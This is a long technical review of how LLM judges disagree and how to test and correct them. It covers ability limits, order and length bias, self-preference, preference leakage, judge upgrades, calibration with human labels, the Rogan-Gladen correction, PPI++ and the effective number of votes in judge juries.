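A judge model that can't solve a problem can still detect whether a solution looks complete, sounds confident and cites known results. If it grades on these features instead of correctness, it passes a polished wrong answer. A more capable judge finds the mistake and fails the answer, so the two disagree.

Son and colleagues measured how hard each problem was for a model by having it try the problem 64 times. As problems got harder, the gap between the scores the model gave to correct and wrong solutions shrank sharply but never quite closed. A judge can therefore still spot some errors in work it could not have done itself.

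The researchers also examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had scored above its average for the problem. Of these, 80 left out steps that a reader would need to check the argument, 77 contained faulty reasoning, and 35 relied on a named result without showing that it applied. These counts don't represent the judge's errors in general, because the researchers chose solutions that a rival method had scored low.

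A judge can also score good answers too low because their style is unfamiliar. Experts tend to write short solutions that leave routine steps to the reader. GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one on only 48.6% of problems, which is about chance level. It scored the average correct solution above the average wrong one on 81.4%.

Very small models may not be able to judge at all. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. With a plain prompt, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) chose the better answer in 44.5% of the difficult chat pairs and 47.8% of the safety pairs, slightly worse than guessing. Letting it reason before choosing hardly helped.

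Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the difficult chat pairs from 60.1% to 78.8%. Two judges with the same underlying model can therefore disagree if only one of them reasons before judging. Lowering the reasoning effort made almost no difference in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's grading task, but those judges had a verified answer to compare with, and the researchers didn't turn reasoning off completely.

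One way to test for lack of ability is to have each judge answer the questions itself. If the judges rarely disagree on questions that both can solve but often disagree where one of them fails, lack of ability is the likely cause. Another way is to add a verified answer to both prompts and see whether the disagreements shrink, though a judge needs some ability to use a reference. When Jayarao and colleagues gave their judges a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reasoning tasks rose from 77.1% to 85.7%, while the 0.6-billion-parameter model's slipped from 51.5% to 50.1%.

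Research problems often have no verified answer. Instead of asking a model to judge a solution to such a problem by reading it, Son and colleagues gave the model the solution as a worked example and asked it to solve related problems whose answers they knew. A correct solution should help more than a wrong one. With GPT-OSS-120B, this method raised the chance that a correct solution outscored a wrong one from 71.4% to 79.6%. The method needs suitable related problems, and experts were paid about $600 for each set of a main problem, its variants and their solutions. It also works poorly on easy questions, because the model solves the related problems with or without help. On a set of contest problems, GPT-OSS-20B put a correct solution first 93.5% of the time with ordinary judging, but only 85.6% of the time with this method.

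### The order or length of the answers affects the verdict

When a judge compares two answers, the one it reads first may have an advantage or a disadvantage. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) reversed the order of the answers in LLMBar, an adversarial set of 419 pairs. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest of their eight judges, changed 32.0% of its verdicts. Four releases of MiniMax's M2 series changed between 11.7% and 14.7%, and the newest, MiniMax-M2.7, changed the most.

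More accurate judges generally changed fewer verdicts. The correlation between accuracy and the share of changed verdicts was −0.957 across the eight judges, but these judges came from only two model families and were compared on one dataset. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also found several strong biases in capable models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the test set it introduced, *JudgeBiasBench*.

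Suppose that 14.7% of a judge's verdicts depend on the order of the answers, and that all of these go to the answer it reads first. A target that always comes first then has a win rate 14.7 points higher than if it always came second, and about 7 points higher than the average of both orders. A second judge that leans towards the last answer would lower the same target's win rate, so the two judges would report different results even if they agreed on the answers' quality.

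To test for position bias, evaluators can run every pair in both orders and count the verdicts that change. Running some pairs twice in the same order shows how often verdicts change through ordinary inconsistency. A faulty parser can also make verdicts depend on order. If it counts every unreadable reply as a vote for the first answer, reversing the order changes the winner even though the judge expressed no preference.

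Yang, Hou and Yang ran into this problem when they let pairs of judges debate their verdicts for up to three rounds. When Qwen3-1.7B debated with the much stronger GLM-5.1, the final verdicts were 31.7 points more accurate than the first-round verdicts. But the program had counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A, and the researchers had not saved the raw replies, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate. They now recommend that evaluators save the raw replies.

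Two judges can also disagree because one favors long answers more than the other. A judge that rewards length raises the scores of targets that write long answers, so replacing it with a less sensitive judge can change the ranking. Yang, Hou and Yang measured length bias by adding a fixed piece of harmless padding. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.547 on their measure, and the MiniMax models scored about 0.13.

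Jayarao and colleagues instead had another model lengthen the worse answer in each pair. Without reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was consistent in 88.3% of cases on reasoning tasks but only 59.5% on difficult chat questions. With reasoning, the figures rose to 95.1% and 71.9%. Length apparently affects judgments most when the difference in quality is subtle. An evaluator who repeats this test should read some of the longer versions, since extra text that explains something may deserve a higher score.

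### The judge favours its own model or a related one

A judge may score its own answers highly because they are better. Suppose it gives its own answers an average of 8 and a rival's answers 7. If trusted human graders also give 8 and 7, the gap reflects quality. If they give 7.2 and 7, quality explains only 0.2 of the judge's one-point gap. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) criticises earlier studies for treating the raw gap as bias, and uses trusted "gold" judgments as a stand-in for true quality.

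Gold judgments are expensive, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to do without them in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Twenty models answered the same 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same question as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from the others. It saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model picked the same answer both times.

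The researchers also needed a baseline. They had each model judge pairs that did not include its own answers, designated one answer in each pair, and counted how often the model picked that answer both times. Then

self-preference = share of pairs won by its own answer − share of pairs won by the designated answer.

Five of the twenty models show the range of results. The last column, which is twice the baseline, estimates how often the judge made the same choice in both orders.

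| Judge | Picks its own answer | Picks the designated answer | Self-preference | Same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points | 87% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 51.0% | 41.5% | +9.5 points | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points | 84% |

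Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference, so an evaluator cannot assume that a judge favours its own answers. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge would have put Claude's answers at a disadvantage.

A self-preference of zero doesn't prove that a judge is fair, as the last column shows. Llama-3.2-3B almost never made the same choice in both orders, so it had little opportunity to favour itself. The researchers propose catching such judges with a separate test on pairs of answers whose scores differ by at least 2.5 points. A judge passes if it picks the better answer at least 80% of the time.

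Subtracting the baseline also does not remove general preferences for style, although Yang, Hu and colleagues say it does. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so the baseline is half the rate of consistent choices, whatever style the judge favours. A judge that favours long answers and also writes long answers would still get a positive score. The method shows that a judge favours its own answers beyond their measured quality, but not whether it would favour anyone else's answers in the same style.

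Measured quality is uncertain too. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the tolerance for "equally good". On 1,000 answers chosen to be hard to tell apart, human experts agreed with the method on whether two answers were equally good in 79.8% of pairs. The main findings held at tolerances from 0 to 0.75, so they probably don't depend on the exact threshold, but they could still reflect a bias that the two scoring models share.

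### Author names can cause bias on their own

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style from the comparison. Ten models judged sets of story requirements that models had selected from a common pool, so the wording gave no clue to which model had chosen each set. Without author names, self-preference disappeared. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, judges scored their own sets slightly lower than other models' sets. When the researchers added names, judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's, even when the labels were false.

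The task left no style to recognise, so judges may still prefer their own style in ordinary text. But the result shows that an evaluator should remove model names before judging, including any that the target mentions in its answer. To check whether names matter, the evaluator can show the judge the same answers under different names. If the scores change systematically, the names must be the cause.

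The test needs a control. Jayarao and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt that attributed an answer to Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert. Without reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge was consistent in 91.2% of cases. When the sentence was about something irrelevant, such as volunteer work at an animal shelter, the judge was consistent in 89.2%. So naming a source reduced consistency no more than an irrelevant remark did. If the researchers had tested only the names, the 8.8% of inconsistent cases might have looked like bias.

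### Related models and shared training data

Many developers train a new model (the student) on answers written by an existing one (the teacher). The student can pick up the teacher's habits of wording and format, and a judge related to the teacher may reward them. Li, Sun and colleagues named this effect in *Preference Leakage* (2025) and distinguished three cases. The judge and the teacher can be the same model, one can be made by further training the other or by training on its outputs, or both can belong to the same model family.

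Their main experiment covered the first case. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. Then they compared the resulting students in pairs, with the teachers as judges. For each student they calculated

leakage = (win rate with its teacher as judge − average win rate) / average win rate,

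where the average is over the two teachers of the pair. The leakage score for the pair is the mean of both students' values.

The highest score was 37.1%, for the Qwen students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions. If two students are otherwise evenly matched, this score means each wins about 69% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 31% when the other teacher does, so the choice of judge would decide which student comes out ahead.

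However, the effect depended on the pair of models. Every pair that included Gemini 1.5 had a score between 13.1% and 37.1%, while the scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were between −1.5% and 2.3%. The study used only three teachers, all from 2024, so Gemini may simply have favored different kinds of answers than the other two did. Because both judges rated the same answers, the results show that each judge in an affected pair rated its own student relatively higher than the other judge did. They cannot show which judge's ratings were more accurate.

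In further experiments with the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, leakage grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data and was stronger on subjective questions. Outsiders can rarely check for leakage directly, because most developers don't publish their training data. Using a judge from a different company doesn't rule out leakage, since the target may have learned from that company's models.

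There is less evidence that judges favor other models from their own family. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers judges that can interpret images as well as text, nine of 12 comparisons between different Qwen-based models showed a preference for the related model. If each comparison were a coin toss, nine or more of 12 would show this preference about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not strong.

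In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage for explanations written by a model from the judge's own family. AI agents built on four models explained what the parts of small neural networks do and what task each whole network performs. Two of those models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged the explanations by comparing them with reference descriptions. The table shows the average scores each judge gave to its own explanations and to the other's.

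| What the judges scored | Judge | GPT-5.4's explanations | Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of each part | GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Role of each part | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Task of the whole network | GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Task of the whole network | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

For explanations of each part's role, Gemini's lead was smaller when Gemini was the judge, the opposite of what self-preference would produce. For explanations of the whole network's task, each judge scored its own a little higher than the other judge did. Both judges ranked the four models in the same order on this measure, as Khan and colleagues point out, but changing the judge almost doubled Gemini's lead, from 12 to 23 points. With 84 networks, that 11-point change amounts to only about nine verdicts.

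The table also shows how to test for family preference using an ordinary judge swap. The evaluator compares the score change for targets related to the new judge with the change for the other targets. If all the scores rise equally, the new judge is just more lenient. If only the related targets' scores rise, the cause may be self-preference or a shared taste, and human graders have to decide whether the higher scores are deserved.

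### The judge is a newer version

To find out how upgrading a judge within the same model family affects its judgments, Yang, Hou and Yang tested four Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7. They ran these eight judges on four datasets with known labels and used GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro as additional reference judges. The table shows how often the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges matched the labels, with the best judge on each dataset for comparison.

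| Dataset | Items | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (adversarial pairs) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (pairs from many domains) | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (sample of human votes) | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers, three grades) | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

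No judge was best on every dataset. A Qwen3 judge almost twenty times the size of the smallest one did far better than it on LLMBar, but no better on PandaLM or Judge's Verdict. Someone who chose a judge by its results on one dataset could easily pick the wrong one for another.

The researchers then used McNemar's test to check each step from one model to the next on each of the three datasets of pairs, for a total of 18 tests. Since a few of 18 tests may look significant by luck, they applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests. Only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B remained significant, on LLMBar (where accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%) and on Chatbot Arena. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points, and none was significant even before the correction.

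The MiniMax releases may still differ in quality. On LLMBar, 2.2 points is about nine pairs, too few to distinguish a small gain from chance. The judges had room to improve on PandaLM, where the best one had a kappa of 0.753 with the human labels, while people reached 0.920 with one another. On Judge's Verdict, the best judge had a kappa of 0.620 and people only 0.562, so the labels there may be too noisy to reveal a better judge.

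Two judges that are each right about 85% of pairs can disagree on up to 30% of them, if they make their mistakes on different pairs. Upgrading a judge can therefore change how it ranks the targets without making it more or less accurate. An evaluator can check for this by having the old and new versions grade the same saved transcripts, drawn from the evaluator's own material instead of a public test of judges. This is best done while both versions are available, because providers sometimes withdraw old ones.

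### The judge is older than the answers

Keeping the same judge is also risky, because the models it grades change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied judges trained specially for grading. The researchers collected answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems from two groups of models. The weaker, mostly older group solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the stronger group solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. The researchers trained three models as judges with each of three methods, which gave nine judges for each group of answers.

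All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The judges may have been out of date, or a stronger model's mistakes may be harder for anyone to spot. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained the judges again on answers from the stronger models and tested them on the same stronger answers as before. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and since the test had not changed, the gain must have come from the newer training data.

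The retrained judges could still grade the older answers, with accuracy between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than that of the judges trained on older answers. But in 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions, by up to 10.2 points. A trained judge with a good record on a public dataset may therefore be less reliable on freshly written items.

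The study tested judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters that had extra training for the task. It didn't test large general-purpose models that receive only a prompt, so it doesn't estimate how quickly those become outdated. An evaluator can check whether either kind is outdated by having people label some answers from the newest targets, then comparing the judge's accuracy on these with its accuracy on older answers of similar difficulty.

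### From symptom to test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One judge's scores crowd at one end, but both judges order the items similarly | Different use of the scale | Plot the scores, move one cut-off until both judges flag equally many items, and count the remaining flips |
| The judges disagree mostly on hard items | One judge lacks the ability | Have each judge solve the items, or add a verified answer to both prompts |
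| The winner changes when the answers trade places | Order bias, inconsistency or a parser fault | Run both orders, repeat some pairs in the same order, and count unreadable replies |
| Targets that write at length do better with one judge | Length bias | Add text that contains nothing new and see whether the verdict changes |
| A judge's own model or its relatives gain more from the swap than other targets | Self-preference, preference leakage or better answers | Compare the shifts of related and unrelated targets, then have people grade the answers without names |
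| Scores change when the judge sees who wrote an answer | Bias from author names | Swap the names, with an irrelevant sentence as a control |
| Results change after an upgrade of the judge | The new version makes different errors | Have both versions grade the same saved transcripts |
| A trained judge does worse on new targets or new questions | Outdated or narrow training data | Compare its accuracy on labelled old and new answers of similar difficulty |

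## Calibrate judges against people and combine them

When judges disagree, the evaluator needs people to grade some of the answers to find out which judge is right. These human labels show how often each judge errs and in which direction. The evaluator can then use the error rates to correct a pass rate or decide whether several judges would do better than one.

### Check the judge on the evaluation's own answers

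The graded answers should come from the evaluation itself, because a judge that does well on one dataset may do badly on another. *Reliability without Validity* ran its 21 judges on three public datasets, MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, and collected about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench tests whether a judge predicts people's preferences, and JudgeBench tests whether it picks the objectively correct answer. The table shows how five of the judges ranked by kappa with the labels (kappa in brackets).

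| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1st (0.51) | 2nd (0.84) | 1st (0.90) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2nd (0.49) | 1st (0.88) | 4th (0.88) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3rd (0.49) | 13th (0.55) | 12th (0.83) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5th (0.47) | 20th (0.28) | 17th (0.77) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17th (0.43) | 5th (0.72) | 10th (0.83) |

The paper's abstract gives the largest move between datasets as 14 places, but in its full ranking Llama 3.3 70B falls 15. Part of the instability comes from MT-Bench, where all 21 judges have kappas between 0.38 and 0.51, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. The datasets also test different abilities. Llama 3.3 70B predicted people's preferences almost as well as the best judges did, but it picked the correct answer in only 66% of the JudgeBench pairs, where random guessing would get 50%.

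Chance agreement can explain only part of the large gap between kappa and raw agreement on MT-Bench (33.8 to 41.3 points), though the researchers attribute the gap to it. If three verdicts (A, B or tie) are equally likely, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, but the researchers report about 0.48. Their raw agreement leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, and their kappa apparently includes them. Without ties, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, as it did for GPT-4. So chance accounts for about 15 points of the gap and ties for most of the rest. Evaluators should compute both figures on the same items and state whether they include ties.

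In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had thirteen judges grade nine models and found that judges with high agreement with people could still assign very different scores. The best judges' scores differed from people's by up to 5 points.

Running a judge several times doesn't replace human labels either. *Reliability without Validity* found that Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts of the judges tested, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992 between runs on MT-Bench. But reversing the order of the answers changed 18.9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 36.7% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as repeatable, and the reversal changed 12.2% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 21.9% on JudgeBench. Repetition exposes only random errors, so a judge that always picked the first answer would look perfectly consistent even though it was no more accurate than chance.

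The researchers recommend five checks before anyone relies on a judge:

1. Report kappa next to raw agreement.
2. Run every pair in both orders.
3. Repeat the verdicts at least three times.
4. Use at least two datasets of different kinds.
5. If the judge is very consistent, make sure that it isn't also strongly biased towards one position.

All five are sensible, but an evaluator could complete them without labelling a single answer from their own evaluation. A judge whose rank shifts by 15 places between two public datasets may well shift again on a third.

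Ideally two people label each answer separately, without seeing the judge's verdict or the target's name. Estimating the false-pass rate takes more labels than it might seem, because the rate depends only on the bad answers. Suppose people label 100 answers and find 30 bad ones. If the judge passes 15% of bad answers, an estimate from those 30 has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Reducing that to 5 points takes roughly 200 bad answers. Labelling only the answers that the judge failed would find bad ones faster, but it would miss every bad answer that the judge passed, which the evaluator needs to count.

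### Correct the pass rate

The formula for the measured rate of harmful answers has a counterpart for pass rates. If a target truly succeeds on a share q of the items, and the judge passes a share TPR (true-positive rate) of its good answers and a share FPR (false-positive rate, another name for the false-pass rate) of its bad ones, then

observed = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR.

The right-hand side equals FPR + q × (TPR − FPR). Subtracting FPR and dividing by the bracket gives the true rate:

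q = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to LLM judges. The judge's error rates come from a calibration set, a group of answers that both people and the judge have graded. The paper also calls for a confidence interval that reflects the limited size of both the calibration set and the test set.

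Statisticians call the denominator, TPR − FPR, Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. The correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by 1/J. An error of one point becomes 1.1 points when J is 0.9, but ten points when J is 0.1, which makes the corrected figure nearly useless.

The formula also requires error rates that fit the target. In an invented example, target X truly succeeds on 70% of items and target Y on 66%. The judge passes 95% of good answers from either one, but it passes 5% of X's bad answers and 25% of Y's, perhaps because Y's mistakes are worded more convincingly. The judge's pass rate for Y is then 0.66 × 0.95 + 0.34 × 0.25 = 0.712.

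| Target | True success rate | Judge reports | Corrected with the average FPR (0.15) | Corrected with its own FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 68.0% | 66.3% | 70% |
| Y | 66% | 71.2% | 70.3% | 66% |

The judge ranks the two targets in the wrong order, with Y 3.2 points ahead. Correcting both with the average FPR widens Y's false lead to 4.0 points. Only correcting each target with its own FPR recovers the true rates. For Y, the corrected rate is (0.712 − 0.25)/(0.95 − 0.25) = 0.66.

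No shared correction could have fixed the order. When both targets get the same FPR, it cancels out of the comparison, and what remains is

corrected lead = observed lead / J.

Since J is below 1 for any imperfect judge, a shared correction stretches whatever lead the judge reported, right or wrong.

### A reversal in real data

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The targets were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each target's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. The test's answer key replaced human labels and gave true success rates of 76.6% for Gemma 3 and 71.8% for Qwen.

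The shared correction used error rates measured only on Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an older model with labeled answers and Gemma a new model without any. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
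| Shared correction | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate corrections | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The shared correction turned a lead of about 5 points into a deficit of 22 to 33, and its confidence intervals excluded the true difference by a wide margin. In the invented example, the judge's FPR differed between the targets, but here the larger difference was in the TPR. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's good answers and 74.6% of Gemma's.

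Unlike in the invented example, separate corrections didn't fix the comparison. For Gemma's answers, J was only 0.09 with Mistral Large and 0.18 with Gemma 4 31B, so the intervals were too wide to be useful.

PPI++, the method in the last row, starts from the labelled answers and uses the judge only to adjust the result:

estimate = labelled success rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the test items − judge's pass rate on the labelled items).

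The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is uninformative, λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies on the labels alone. In biology, PPI++ got the direction right but made the lead almost three times too large. Because the judges were so poor, it relied mostly on the labels for about 240 questions, and Gemma may have done unusually well on those.

On mathematics questions the judges were much better, and the two targets were nearly tied, with Gemma ahead by 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 or 5.7 points, depending on the judge, with intervals that excluded a tie. PPI++ estimates were within a point of the true value.

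A judge can also get a comparison right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, but only 33% and 31% were correct. Because it overrated both models by about the same amount, the 2.5-point lead it gave Gemma was almost exactly right.

So an evaluator who wants to compare targets should have people label answers from every one of them. The labelling grows in proportion to the number of targets, so ten targets need ten times as much as one. If the budget doesn't allow that, the evaluator can label answers from the two or three targets whose order matters most and present the results for the rest as uncorrected. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates and J for each target, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between targets.

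### Why extra votes add so little

Another approach is to replace one large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families, as Pat Verga and colleagues did in their 2024 paper *Replacing judges with juries*. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report that the panel matched human judgment better, showed less self-preference and cost much less. However, Kohli points out in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) that the panel was compared with the average single judge, which is easier to beat than the best one.

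The hope behind a jury is that one judge's mistakes will be outvoted by the others. That only works if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose K votes each have an error variance of v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is v × (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K. For N independent votes it would be v/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

N = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

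Five votes with a correlation of ρ = 0.7 are worth 5/3.8, or about 1.3 independent votes. Adding more votes hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.43 here.

Correlations this high are normal when one model votes repeatedly. Yang, Hou and Yang asked the same judge for several verdicts on each LLMBar pair, with enough randomness for the verdicts to vary. The error correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Formulas that assumed independent votes predicted the juries' accuracy with a median error of 7.8 points. Using the measured correlation reduced the median error to 0.8 points.

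They also report that Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2% when it voted five times instead of once. This judge is a poor illustration of the problem because it is wrong more often than it is right, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%.

Using different models as judges helps, but their errors still overlap. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer for each pair. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

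That jury reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for its average member and 71.8% for its best one. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But the best judge varied across the datasets, and an evaluator needs human labels to identify it. Without labels, a jury is a reasonable way to avoid relying on a bad judge.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared juries of older, smaller open models with juries of the leading commercial ones. Their results on pairs from RewardBench, together with the juries above, show that you can tell little about a jury from how many judges it has.

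| Jury | Votes | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 judge, five times | 5 | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.0 |
| One MiniMax judge, five times | 5 | 0.66 to 0.71 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

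The three leading models come from different companies, but their errors were at least as similar to one another as those of three Gemini models. Choosing judges from different providers therefore doesn't make them independent.

Some of that similarity may come from the labels. If a label is wrong, every good judge disagrees with it, and the analysis counts this as a shared mistake. If two judges are each independently wrong on 5% of items, and 3% of the labels are wrong, their measured error correlation is 0.33. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they ran this test on the small open models, which are wrong on more than a third of items, so it is weak evidence about judges with 92% accuracy.

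The researchers also warn that the effective number of votes does not measure accuracy. The three leading models had only 1.4 effective votes, but their majority was right on 93.3% of pairs. The mixed jury of eleven had 3.8 and was right on 91.5%. On a set of safety comparisons, the eleven did better, at 71.3% against 68.0% for the three. The three averaged 71% on that set when judging alone, so combining them made the result slightly worse.

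The effective number shows how much confidence the votes justify. Ten judges who each read 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs and tested whether one set of answers was significantly better than another. In 28% of the samples on one topic, the difference was significant only if they treated every vote as independent. An evaluator should combine the votes on each item before counting items.

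### What averaging different judges can fix

Vaugrante and Hagendorff got a more encouraging result by averaging the scores of three judges with different models. The average deviation from the human mean fell by 37% for sentiment and by 35% for toxicity, from 0.16 points to about 0.10 on the 7-point toxicity scale. The judges in these groups could also differ in prompt and rating scale. When only the model varied, the reductions were 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity. Most of the gain came from adding a second judge, and going beyond three added little.

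This doesn't contradict the poor results of Yang, Hou and Yang, because the two studies measured different things. Error correlation shows whether two judges' errors rise and fall together from item to item. It takes no account of whether a judge scores too high or too low on average. Three invented sentences make the difference clear:

| Sentence | Judge A's error | Judge B's error | Error of their average |
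|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| 2 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Mean | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Judge A scores too high and judge B too low by the same amount, so averaging their scores removes the bias, even though their errors are perfectly correlated and the formula therefore counts them as a single vote. Yang, Hou and Yang's repeated votes could not cancel bias this way, since one model has the same bias in every vote. Repetition can only average out random errors, and their judges made few of them.

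Averaging judges cancels their biases only if the biases point in opposite directions. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's grading task, Gemini 3.7 Flash raised the pass rate by 5.6 points and GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it by 0.8. Their average would be 2.4 points too high, which is much better than Gemini alone but worse than GPT-5.6 Terra alone. Gemini and GLM-5.3 both passed too many answers, so combining them would have left an error of about 4 points.

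Two or three judges from different model families are a good default when human labels are scarce. The evaluator should publish each judge's result alongside the average, because wide disagreement among them is a warning sign. If human labels show that one judge is clearly better on the answers being evaluated, using that judge alone and correcting its pass rate is better.

### Give better judges more weight

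An average treats a good judge and a poor one alike. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, weight the judges without any human labels. Their method uses pairwise choices and assumes that

probability that judge k prefers target i to target j = σ(γₖ × (sᵢ − sⱼ)),

where s is a target's quality, γ measures how sharply a judge tells targets apart, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If two targets differ by 0.5 in quality, a judge with a γ of 3.5 prefers the better one 85% of the time. A judge with a γ of 0.05 does so 51% of the time and is practically guessing. The method finds the values of s and γ that best fit all the verdicts together, so a judge whose choices look random has little influence on the ranking.

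For 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena and ten judges, the weighted ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.9955 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.9699 for equal weights. Weighting reduced the sum of squared rank differences from 40 to 6, so it removed most of the differences in rank, even though both correlations are close to 1. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, where most people would have put it at the time, but this means little because GPT-4's score of 0.728 is indistinguishable from the 0.725 of Claude-v1 in second place.

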